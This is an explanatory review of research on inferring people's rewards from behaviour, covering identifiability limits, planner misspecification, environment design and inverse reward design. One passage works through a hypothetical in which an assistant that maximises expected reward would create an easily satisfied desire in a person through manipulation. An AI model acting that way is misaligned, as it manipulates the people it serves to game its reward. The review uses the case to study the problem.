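Some kinds of choice allow a limit that doesn't depend on ε or T. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) covers cases such as picking a fixed number of items from those on offer. If a shopper takes an apple and could have swapped it for a pear, the shopper values the apple more. A recommender that follows every ranking it has learned can be wrong only when it is missing a ranking, and each mistake reveals at least one missing ranking. Ten items form 45 pairs, so the recommender makes at most 45 mistakes, no matter how many rounds there are.

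An agent can make few mistakes without knowing the reward. If the same task keeps coming up, for example, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never err again. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could cause another mistake, the agent's estimate of each unknown number is within ε of the truth. But an agent that can't choose its tasks can't ensure that this condition is met.

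An agent that can choose known bonuses to add to a person's reward needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations to estimate the personal reward to within ε, and the environment can stay the same. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state, and the agent adjusts the bonus for staying until the person is nearly indifferent between the two. Because the bonus is in known units, this also reveals the scale of the personal reward, which the agent could not learn by changing only the environment.

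The mistake bounds also depend on how the person gives corrections. In practice, people demonstrate single trajectories rather than whole policies. Amin and colleagues require the person to take over from the exact state where the agent erred, since a person who restarted from the beginning might never reach that state. Averaging out the randomness of single trajectories multiplies the ellipsoid bound by roughly 1/ε², or 100 when ε is 0.1.

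### Where would the current guess fail?

The greedy rule of Amin and Singh treats all uncertainty about the reward as equally important, even where it makes no difference to behaviour. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment where acting on the current belief would cost the most. The belief gives each candidate reward a probability. For each environment, they calculate

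lowest achievable value of: average over candidates of (best return for that candidate − return of the policy)

and pick the environment where this number is highest.

We can try this on the corridor of seven squares, where the mouse starts on square 4 and the person's goal is equally likely to be the cheese or the corner. With the cheese in the corner, one policy is best for both goals, so the score is 0. With the cheese on square 7, the best compromise is to touch the corner and then run to the cheese. This loses no reward if the goal is the corner and 0.38 if it is the cheese, so the score is 0.19, and the observer would choose this maze. If a wall on square 6 blocks the cheese, the score is 0 because going to the corner loses no reward under either goal. The observer would therefore not choose that maze, even though seeing the person steer right in it would rule out the corner as the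 goal.

In one maze experiment, a simulated person headed for the nearest of three goals and avoided lava. Watching the person in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Choosing the mazes revealed all three goals and most of the lava in three rounds, with two demonstrations per round. Using random mazes revealed only some of the goals, and some of those mazes had no solution.

The advantage was less consistent in simulated control tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations, then tested it in altered versions of the task for which it had no demonstrations. In the table, a score of 100 matches the demonstrator's performance and 0 matches that of a random policy.

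| Task | Reward from chosen environments | Reward from random environments | Reward from one environment | Copying the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Much of the benefit in Hopper and HalfCheetah came simply from having several environments. Random environments did as well as chosen ones, within the margin of error. In Swimmer, just copying the demonstrated behavior beat every method that learned a reward. Changing gravity and the swimmer's body barely changed which actions worked, so there was little need to know the goal.

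### The value of an unsolvable maze

Villin and colleagues choose environments by how much they would add to what the observer already knows. Their rule picks the environment where the person's behaviour is most sensitive to the changes in the reward that earlier demonstrations give the least information about. Their guarantee requires a warm-up, in which the observer uses every environment in turn until the reward estimate is good enough to guide the choice. After that, the largest loss across the available environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. If the observer keeps taking the environments in turn instead, and most of them are redundant, the guarantee gets worse in proportion to the number of environments.

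Their experiments suggest that the warm-up mostly hurts performance. On a menu of 100 random mazes, the new rule without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. With a warm-up, it needed about 60 to do as well. In the sets of ten environments where some were near-duplicates, the largest loss in new environments was 0.20 with taking turns, 0.17 with the regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues, and 0.13 with the new rule without a warm-up. When the environments all differed to a similar degree, choosing among them made little difference.

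The new rule often picked mazes in which walls cut off all three goals. A soft-optimal person who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all reachable squares have the same reward. These mazes are therefore informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues considered them worthless. The inference about rewards assumes that people in such a maze behave exactly as the model predicts. Someone who gave up and stayed on one square would appear to prefer that square.

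Some earlier methods stay in one environment and ask for the person's action wherever the current reward estimate leaves that action most uncertain. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the uncertainty may remain because several actions are equally good, in which case further answers add nothing.

An experimenter may be able to use imagined environments instead of building them. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) show people two robot routes in an imagined setting, such as a street map where gravel has replaced the grass, and ask which they prefer. A program samples rewards that fit the answers so far, works out the best route under each, and searches for a setting where comparing two of these routes would be most informative. In a study with 25 people and six comparisons per task, the learned rewards had a median correlation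 with the target reward of 0.97 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.78 for street navigation. Random routes in random settings gave 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference in the coffee task was not statistically significant. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study doesn't test whether the method can find people's own preferences.

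### What the subject has to do

The binary search depends on perfect choices, and a mistake can go unnoticed. Suppose the agent in the four-state example gambles by mistake in state B in experiment 3. The range for B becomes 0 to 0.5, which excludes the true value of 0.7. Three correct choices then narrow it to between 0.44 and 0.5. Any sequence of choices fits some reward, so the experimenter can't detect the mistake without repeating the first gamble. Other methods tolerate some errors. Oki and Sakaue's method can handle C rounds in which the person chooses badly, but its loss bound becomes C + 1 times as large. In Villin and colleagues' method, using the wrong value for the person's decisiveness adds an error that grows with how far the person is from optimal.

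The subject must also understand each new environment from the start. A mouse in its twenty-fifth maze has to explore before it can take the shortest path, and an observer who assumes optimal behaviour will mistake its detours for preferences. People adapt faster when the changes are familiar. Villin and colleagues suggest changing the weight of an object a robot operator has to move, or the road conditions in a driving simulator, both of which cost much less than a skilled demonstration.

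Finally, the reward has to stay the same across environments. Amin and colleagues allow for changing goals only through the task reward, which the agent knows. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) cites a suggestion that animals' goals shift with fatigue, satiation and curiosity. A mouse that finds cheese in every maze will be less hungry by the sixteenth, and an experimenter who combines all its choices will estimate a value for cheese that fits the mouse neither when it is hungry nor when it is full. Repeating the first maze at the end would show whether the mouse still makes the same choices.

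## What if the person observed is not acting optimally?

Every identification theorem so far assumes that the observer knows how a person's reward turns into behaviour. People procrastinate, misjudge odds and repeat the same mistakes, so an observer might also try to use the data to learn how they make choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't determine both a person's reward and how they choose.

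They model a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is whatever turns a reward into a policy, including every bias and mistake. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person if the planner turns that reward into the person's policy. As in the earlier theorems, the observer already knows the policy.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In the three-square corridor, the person always presses left. All these pairs are compatible with that:

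| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best actions | 1 on square 1, 0 elsewhere |
| Takes the worst actions | −1 on square 1, 0 elsewhere |
| Takes the action that pays most right now | 1 for pressing left, 0 for pressing right |
| Takes the action that pays least right now | −1 for pressing left, 0 for pressing right |
| Presses left whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

The last planner ignores its reward, so pairing it with any other reward would fit the person's behavior equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate because they only restate what the person does.

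Changing the environment doesn't help either. Swapping the buttons could separate a liking for square 1 from a liking for the left button, but only because the planner was fixed. If the state records the layout as well as the person's square, the policy covers every layout, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person would do in each layout fits that whole policy. The pair with the worst planner and the negative reward also predicts correctly in every layout, because the two reversals cancel.

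An assistant that knows only the policy therefore can't rule out that it is serving the wrong reward, and the possible loss is large. The assistant's regret under any reward is the best possible return minus its own return, and its regret under the negative of that reward is its own return minus the worst possible one. The two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst returns, so at least one of them is at least half the gap. With a reward of 1 on square 1, a person who starts on square 3 can get a return between 0 and 8.1, so every policy has a regret of at least 4.05 under either that reward or its negative.

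### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

When too many hypotheses fit the data, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. They prove that any compatible pair can be turned into a degenerate one while adding little complexity.

Suppose the shortest program for a compatible pair is a million bits long. Adding a short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the person's policy. A second short instruction builds a degenerate pair from that policy. Its reward function gives 1 for the action the policy selects and 0 for any other, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the two instructions take 1,000 bits in total, this pair needs at most 1,001,000 bits, so it is nearly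 as simple as the simplest compatible pair. The other degenerate pairs are just as easy to build. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

A degenerate pair can be about as short to describe as a pair with a real goal. Its planner doesn't have to list a move for every situation, because it can contain the much shorter description "get to square 1" and compute the moves from that, while the reward stays at zero.

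A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right pair is the shortest. The proof assumes a language in which the extra instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting running time as part of complexity doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but probably not others that divide the complexity between the two.

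All this proves that simplicity can't single out the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They argue that the right pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. A pair that settles such questions contains information that the policy does not. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody can prove it without defining the right pair, and a good definition would nearly solve the original problem.

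### What could select a pair instead

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation can't supply them. People seem to have such assumptions already. Spectators who watch a chess player blunder, for example, don't conclude that she wanted to lose. The impossibility result applies to the spectators too, so if they agree about what she wanted, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour.

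Soft-optimality is one such assumption. It fixes the planner, so the earlier identification theorems apply again, but it treats all mistakes as random. Someone who puts off the dentist week after week would therefore appear not to mind toothache.

The choice of assumption matters even more when an assistant can change the person's behaviour. If someone buys a product after a manipulative advert, one planner implies that they wanted it and another that the advert overrode what they wanted. Suppose an assistant gives the first reading a probability of only 1%, but could create a desire so easy to satisfy that satisfying it would score 1,000 under that reading, compared with 5 for giving the person what they wanted before. Creating the desire has an expected score of 10 even if the person then gets nothing they originally wanted, so an assistant that maximises expected reward would create it.

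Evidence about how the person's brain makes decisions could help. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house and Bob can beat her only with the last two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging his hand by his confidence. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call. Seeing how she reached her decision would settle which is right, because in the first case she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while in the second she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is low. But the observer would have to know which part of her brain represents "chance of winning", which is itself hard to work out.

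A more practical approach is to allow only a few kinds of planner and estimate which one fits. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier work that builds in known human tendencies, such as risk aversion or a steeper discount on the near future. They also report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step and ran into serious practical difficulties.

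Even within a small family of planners, it can be hard to tell which one a person uses. Someone with present bias multiplies all future rewards by an extra factor, say 0.8, on top of ordinary discounting. They take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, because £110 tomorrow is worth about £88 to them now. But they prefer £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30, because the extra factor then applies to both. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies people who foresee their own present bias. Economists usually try to identify discounting with exclusion restrictions, for example by finding something that changes a person's prospects without changing their reward today. The paper shows that such restrictions usually determine both the ordinary discount factor and the extra one, but that estimates tend to be imprecise. The restrictions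 don't capture reversals like the one above, which are the clearest sign of present bias.

### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

No planner an observer specifies will describe people perfectly, so the observer needs to know how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyze this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* for an observer who assumes one planner while the person uses another.

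The error is the distance between the learned reward and the true one, ignoring differences that come from potential shaping, rescaling or moving reward between next states. The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an error bound of 0.5 or more is nearly worthless.

Their condition for soft-optimal planners is that a person with any reward R behaves exactly as the assumed planner would for some reward within ε of R. The error is sure to stay within ε if and only if this holds. A shopper who plans as assumed but acts as if chocolate were slightly tastier than it is meets the condition. If the observer instead assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, no guarantee is possible for small ε, because optimal behaviour doesn't determine the ranking of policies even when the assumption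 is right.

Skalse and Abate then show that a planner that is nearly right can still give a reward that is badly wrong. If small changes in the reward always make small changes in the assumed behaviour, as with soft-optimal planners, then even the tiniest error in the predicted policy can lead to a reward with nearly the opposite ranking. Suppose a soft-optimal person values one option 0.01 more than another. With β at 1, they choose it 50.25% of the time. If they valued it 0.01 less than the other, they would choose it 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance ignores how strong a preference is, and the person in this example hardly cares which option they get.

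A wrong discount factor can reverse a strong preference. In the two-state example, the person gets 1 per step in B, has a discount factor of 0.5 and heads for B 62% of the time. Suppose the observer thinks the discount factor is 0.6. Every reward that fits then has the form

log π(a|s) + v(s) − 0.6 × E[v(s′)]

where the observer is free to choose v. If v is 10 higher in B than in A, an agent that receives this reward and uses the correct factor of 0.5 heads for B only 38% of the time. The terms in v would cancel over time with a factor of 0.6. With 0.5, they leave a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1 for heading to B, which outweighs the 0.5 in its favour.

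Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however close the two discount factors are. No guarantee below 0.5 is possible as long as actions affect what happens next. The same result holds for an observer who is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities, as rewards like those in the icy-floor example show. But a wrong value for the person's decisiveness does no harm under their measure, because it only rescales the reward.

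These are worst cases, and a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Such a pair can be extreme. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.501, v would have to be more than 500 higher in B to reverse the preference. An observer who knew that the reward depends only on the state would make a much smaller mistake, even with 0.6 in place of 0.501, and conclude that the reward in B is 0.83 instead of 1. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward is still among the candidates. They also cite more encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021, in which a wrong planner led to large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate.

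### When people choose by what they expect

People judge more than what is in front of them, and a common mistake about the planner is to ignore this. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The table gives each food a value for its taste and another for the health benefit Alice expects.

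| Food | Alice eats for her health | Alice likes vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | −1 + 5 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Ice cream | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| A healthy ice cream | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Vegetables score 2 higher than ordinary ice cream in both columns, so a soft-optimal Alice with β at 1 picks them 88% of the time either way. An assistant that ignores her expectations concludes that she enjoys vegetables more, and so cooks them more often. But if she eats for her health, she would be much happier with the healthy ice cream. Offering her a choice between the healthy ice cream and vegetables would help show why she picks vegetables, since she would take the ice cream 95% of the time if she eats for her health and 12% of the time if she enjoys vegetables more.

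The standard way of learning a reward from comparisons involves the same mistake as the assistant's, because it assumes that people comparing two short trajectories add up the rewards within each and ignore what comes next. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also count the value of the state where each trajectory ends. Their Theorem 2 covers comparisons of single steps that begin in the same state. If a chain of such comparisons links all the states and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant.

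The proof compares two steps that begin in the same state, so the reward there cancels and the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states. The standard method treats this difference in value as a difference in reward. The chain of comparisons then fixes the differences between all the states.

This is total conflation of reward and value. In the three-state example, Theorem 3 shows that the best policy for the learned reward always earns −1 per step, the worst possible, once M exceeds a threshold that is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. With M at 100, the learned reward is about 97 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and about 1.9 per step for always moving. Longer trajectories would produce a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be harmful too.

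Comparisons like these contain information only about value. An observer who knew the environment, and knew that the person's expectations were correct, could still work backwards from it:

reward of a state = its value − the best average value of the next state + the best long-run average reward

At the instrumental goal, this gives 97.06 − 99.03 + 0.97 = −1, which is correct. The answer will be wrong if the person's expectations are wrong.

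*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't require the person to have correct expectations. For example, suppose a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. Route A takes one step to the left edge of a grid, and route B takes two steps. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer A. A method that assumes the person understands the grid would infer that they like the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's method instead fits two functions at once, a reward for each state and action and a value for each end state. The mistaken belief then leads to a high value at the left edge without changing the inferred reward.

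A richer set of comparisons makes this possible. When two trajectories end in the same state, the expectations cancel, leaving only the rewards collected on the way. In the three-state example, someone could compare going straight from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal with waiting a step first. They would prefer to go straight, which shows that they don't value the instrumental goal for its own sake.

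The Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which, if a reward function and a value function together fit all of a person's comparisons, the reward function must express that person's real preferences. First, some reward function must describe what the person wants over the long run. Second, the person must judge every trajectory by imagining how it would continue, using a single picture of the environment and the agent's behaviour in which the starting point can't affect the long-run average reward. That picture can be false, so the theorem is more robust to mistaken beliefs than to reasoning that changes from one question to the next.

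### Separating preferences from beliefs

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from decisions such as when to replace a machine. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews both fields and treats a person's behaviour as the result of a reward, a discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to. Choices alone can't determine all three. In the two-state example, the policy provides only two independent numbers, but there are four rewards, four believed probabilities and a discount factor to find.

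The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate those beliefs from records of what followed each action. Rawat and Rust point out that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating probabilities, still depend on this assumption.

The assumption that the person knows how the environment works can fail just when an observer most needs it. Swapping the buttons in the two-state example should show whether the person likes state B or only likes certain buttons. But if nobody tells the person about the swap, they will keep pressing the same buttons and now head for B 38% of the time, exactly as they would if they cared only about the buttons. An observer who assumes the person knows about the swap will then pick the wrong reward, even though the two environments pass the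 test for identifying the reward.

Rawat and Rust describe several kinds of extra information that can help:

- **An action with a known reward.** If the beliefs and the discount factor are known, knowing the reward of one action in each state is enough to calculate all the others. Lee, Sudhir and Wang used this in 2026 to study readers of serialised fiction, by assuming that a reader who quits gets zero from then on. If the assumed reward is wrong, the model still fits the observed choices perfectly but can mispredict new ones.
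- **Known rewards throughout.** A tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. Anderson and colleagues (2025) could therefore infer what professional players believed about their chances with each direction of serve, with some further assumptions about the form of those beliefs.
- **People with different planning horizons.** Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that observing experts who plan over different lengths of time can identify both the rewards and the discount factor.

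Anderson and colleagues concluded that the tennis players served suboptimally because they misjudged their chances. But a bad choice can come from either a false belief or a failure to work out the best action, and Rawat and Rust found little research on telling the two apart. An assistant would need to know the cause, because better information would help with a false belief but might not help someone who can't work out what it implies.

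An observer can at least test all the assumptions together by predicting how people will react to a change. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model estimated from the control group alone accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change.

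## What can be done while several rewards still fit?

An agent may have to act before anyone has worked out which candidate reward is the intended one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for a robot whose designer has written down a reward. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

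### A written reward as evidence

Alice programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to meet dirt and grass, so her reward covers those. After deployment the robot meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise because she never thought of it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice chose her reward because it made the robot behave well in the environments she had in mind. If the true reward is R, the probability that she writes the reward w is

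P(w | R) = exp(β × return under R of the behaviour that w produces in training) / Z(R)

β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(R) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The robot multiplies P(w | R) by the prior probability of R, then rescales the result to get its belief about R.

Suppose the target is worth 10, each dirt square subtracts 1 and each grass square subtracts 3. On the training map, a route over four dirt squares is worth 6 and one over two grass squares is worth 4. Alice could write a reward that penalises grass heavily, which sends the robot over the dirt, or one that penalises both terrains equally, which sends it over the grass. With β at 1, she writes the first with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or 0.88.

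Suppose two candidates match on all this, but lava is harmless under one and carries a penalty of 50 under the other. The training map has no lava, so Alice would write the same reward with probability 0.88 under either, and a robot that found them equally likely before still does. Under a candidate that penalizes grass no more than dirt, the probability would be only 0.12. Alice's reward is therefore good evidence about the penalty for grass, but it doesn't help the robot determine the penalty for lava.

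On a new map, the robot can cross two dirt squares and one lava square, or go around over five dirt squares.

| Route | Lava harmless | Lava costs 50 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 8 | −42 | −17 | −42 |
| Around it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Going around has both the better average and the better worst case. But a robot that averages would cross if it gave the dangerous candidate a probability below 6%. It would also cross if one candidate gave lava a reward of −50 and the other gave it +50, because these average to zero, as in the literal reading. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging amounts to planning with a single reward, so it ignores the uncertainty the robot has just computed. Their robot instead samples candidates from its belief and picks the route with the best worst case among them.

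Worst-case planning can fail because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Adding 100 to the reward for both routes under the dangerous candidate doesn't change which route scores higher under it. But the worst cases become 8 for the lava route and 5 for the other, so the robot drives into the lava. To avoid this, the robot must measure every candidate from a common reference, such as the reward for staying where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three references and got the best results by counting the robot's training behaviour as zero under every candidate. They also found it safer to assume the worst about each square separately, because a small sample of candidates may include one that penalises lava and another that penalises grass, but none that penalises both.

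The method was tested on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have worked in training, so the robot headed for a square that both identified as the target.

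In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector. Each terrain produced 50 noisy readings, and Alice's reward was a formula fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target. Many formulas fit those examples but assign different rewards to lava, so cautious planning still kept the robot away from it. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

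Calculating Z(R) takes a lot of computation because it requires planning with every reward Alice could have written. One shortcut treats the behaviour that her reward produced in training as β demonstrations by Alice, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. Her written reward then provides no information about the intended reward that demonstrations couldn't provide.

### Choosing from the feasible set

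Suppose an assistant orders dinner for someone, and three equally likely rewards fit everything it has seen.

| Dish | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 9 |
| Pasta | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Salad | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

An assistant that picks one of the rewards arbitrarily will order curry or salad. One that picks the dish with the best average will order curry, and one that minimises worst-case regret will order pasta. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) find all three rules in existing methods. Many popular algorithms choose a reward arbitrarily, and the resulting rewards have repeatedly generalised badly in experiments.

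Averaging is easy to compute. The policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average return, so the agent only has to plan with the average of the candidate rewards, as in the lava example.

The result depends on the weights given to the candidates. A common choice treats all rewards within a fixed range as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some behaviours over others. Suppose a very patient agent can stay in a room with one activity or move permanently to a room with two. If each activity's reward is a random number from the same range, the best of the three is in the second room two times out of three. The agent is therefore considered twice as likely to move as to stay before anyone has observed it. Lazzati and Metelli propose weights that make every policy equally likely in advance, and they derive a formula for the resulting average reward.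 This may not be an improvement, because the weights now depend on the layout of the environment, and a person's tastes presumably don't.

The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but this means it would choose pasta even if reward C had a probability of only 1%. It also needs a limit on the size of rewards, because otherwise scaling up a candidate reward can make the regret arbitrarily large. Even with a limit, the calculation is hard in general.

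No candidate in the table recommends pasta, so an assistant can order it only by planning with a reward that the evidence rules out. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that the reward with the smallest worst-case error can lie outside the feasible set. In the paper's example, someone who is late drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. They may always drive that fast, or they may speed only when late. To minimize the worst-case error, an observer predicting their speed on a day when they aren't late should say 75. That prediction is wrong by 25 either way, while a prediction of 50 or 100 could be wrong by 50.

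When the error behaves like an ordinary distance, no choice of reward is guaranteed to do better than halve the worst-case error like this. When the error is regret, the reduction can be larger. Suppose one candidate rewards tea and coffee equally and gives nothing for water, while the other rewards coffee and water equally and gives nothing for tea. An agent that plans with the first candidate may serve tea, which is worthless if the second is right. An agent that plans with a reward for coffee alone will serve coffee, which is a best choice under both candidates, even though that reward matches neither.

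The drawback is that each use of the reward needs its own choice. In a small road simulation, Lazzati and Metelli estimated how much more reward one way of driving would earn than another. The evidence allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes zero, the evidence didn't show which way of driving was better. Their method chose the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39.

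### Two sources that disagree

All these rules assume that the true reward is in the feasible set. If a robot learns from two sources and has the wrong model of one of them, the true reward may be outside that set. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in to temptation.

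The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the likelihoods. Here are some made-up numbers for a robot that trusts both sources too much.

| What Alice wants | Likelihood of her words | Likelihood of her choices | Product | Belief after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 7.6% |
| Cake | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.000009 | 7.6% |
| Pasta | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 84.7% |

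The robot is now fairly sure that Alice wants pasta, which she has neither asked for nor eaten. Pasta comes out ahead because both sources of evidence make it merely unlikely, while each nearly rules out the option the other most supports. Multiplying the two sources' probabilities gives a tiny number for every option, which was the sign that one of the models was wrong, but rescaling hides this.

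Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the robot to become less certain in such cases. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, starts with one reward learned from each source and mixes the behaviours they lead to. It picks a random fraction, simulates that fraction of a set of trajectories using an agent with the first reward and the rest using an agent with the second, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set. Repeating this with new fractions gives a distribution over rewards.

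Optimising any reward in the distribution produces a blend of the two original behaviours. If rewards are weighted sums of features, the true return of a blend is a weighted average of the two true returns, so the robot can't do worse than it would by following the worse of its two sources. For example, if following Alice's words would earn 10 and following her choices would earn 2, the robot earns between 2 and 10 whichever reward in the distribution it optimises.

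That doesn't help much if both sources are wrong. In a simulated kitchen, a robot could irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One reward gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. Since neither reward favored pasta, a robot using the method made dough, which it needed for both cake and toast. But both 3s could be mistakes, in which case Alice wants pasta and the robot can no longer make it. A variant that mixes the two rewards weight by weight allows for this, so it left the flour alone, getting less done because it assumed less about its sources.

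### What caution costs

The kitchen robot decided when to stop by comparing each action with waiting. For every candidate reward, it calculated how much the action would reduce the return it could still achieve, compared with waiting. It then subtracted a multiple of the average reduction from the action's value. This penalty let the robot follow a plan until the next step would rule out something Alice might want.

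How well this works depends on which candidate rewards the robot considers plausible. In one test, both sources indicated that Alice wanted cake. A simpler method that treated each weight as a noisy measurement left open the possibility that she disliked it, and its robot failed to bake one. Even Multitask Inverse Reward Design sometimes left the robot doing nothing when it should have made dough.

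Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their robot, which would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the extreme case, the candidates include both a reward and its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this must happen when an observer knows nothing about how a person chooses. Any option that gains under one of these two rewards loses under the other, so if the robot measures every option against staying put, no option has a worst case above zero and the robot never needs to move.

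Asking a question can earn a robot more reward than being cautious. In the lava example, a robot that finds the two candidates equally likely gets 5 by going around. If it could ask first, it would get 8 half the time and 5 otherwise, an average of 6.5, so the answer is worth 1.5.

### Questions for the designer

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, work out which questions are worth asking. In their example, an assistant buys flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. The best flight in training is nonstop and costs $7. Alice writes a reward that penalises price and stopovers, sees the assistant choose that flight and thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten about overnight legs, and the assistant can't infer how she feels about them from the fact that her reward selects the $7 flight.

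The assistant therefore asks Alice to choose between two other rewards. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't want either flight while the $7 one is available, but she prefers the second reward, which shows that avoiding a night in the air is worth the extra $2 to her. Asking about second-best options like these gives the assistant information that a single finished reward doesn't.

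The program scores each possible question by its uncertainty about Alice's answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew her reward. Subtracting the second term rules out questions she would answer more or less at random. In tests with simulated users, even randomly chosen questions, each asking the user to pick from a small set of rewards, beat plain inverse reward design after about five questions. Choosing the questions by score improved the results further.

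Mindermann and colleagues also let the user answer some questions by setting one or a few weights while the program fixed the rest. A later extension, *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), left out these questions for performance reasons. Questions about simple weighted sums were enough to infer rewards with hundreds of interactions between features. But when the program assumed that the true reward was also a simple sum, it gave the wrong answer a high probability and did badly in new environments.

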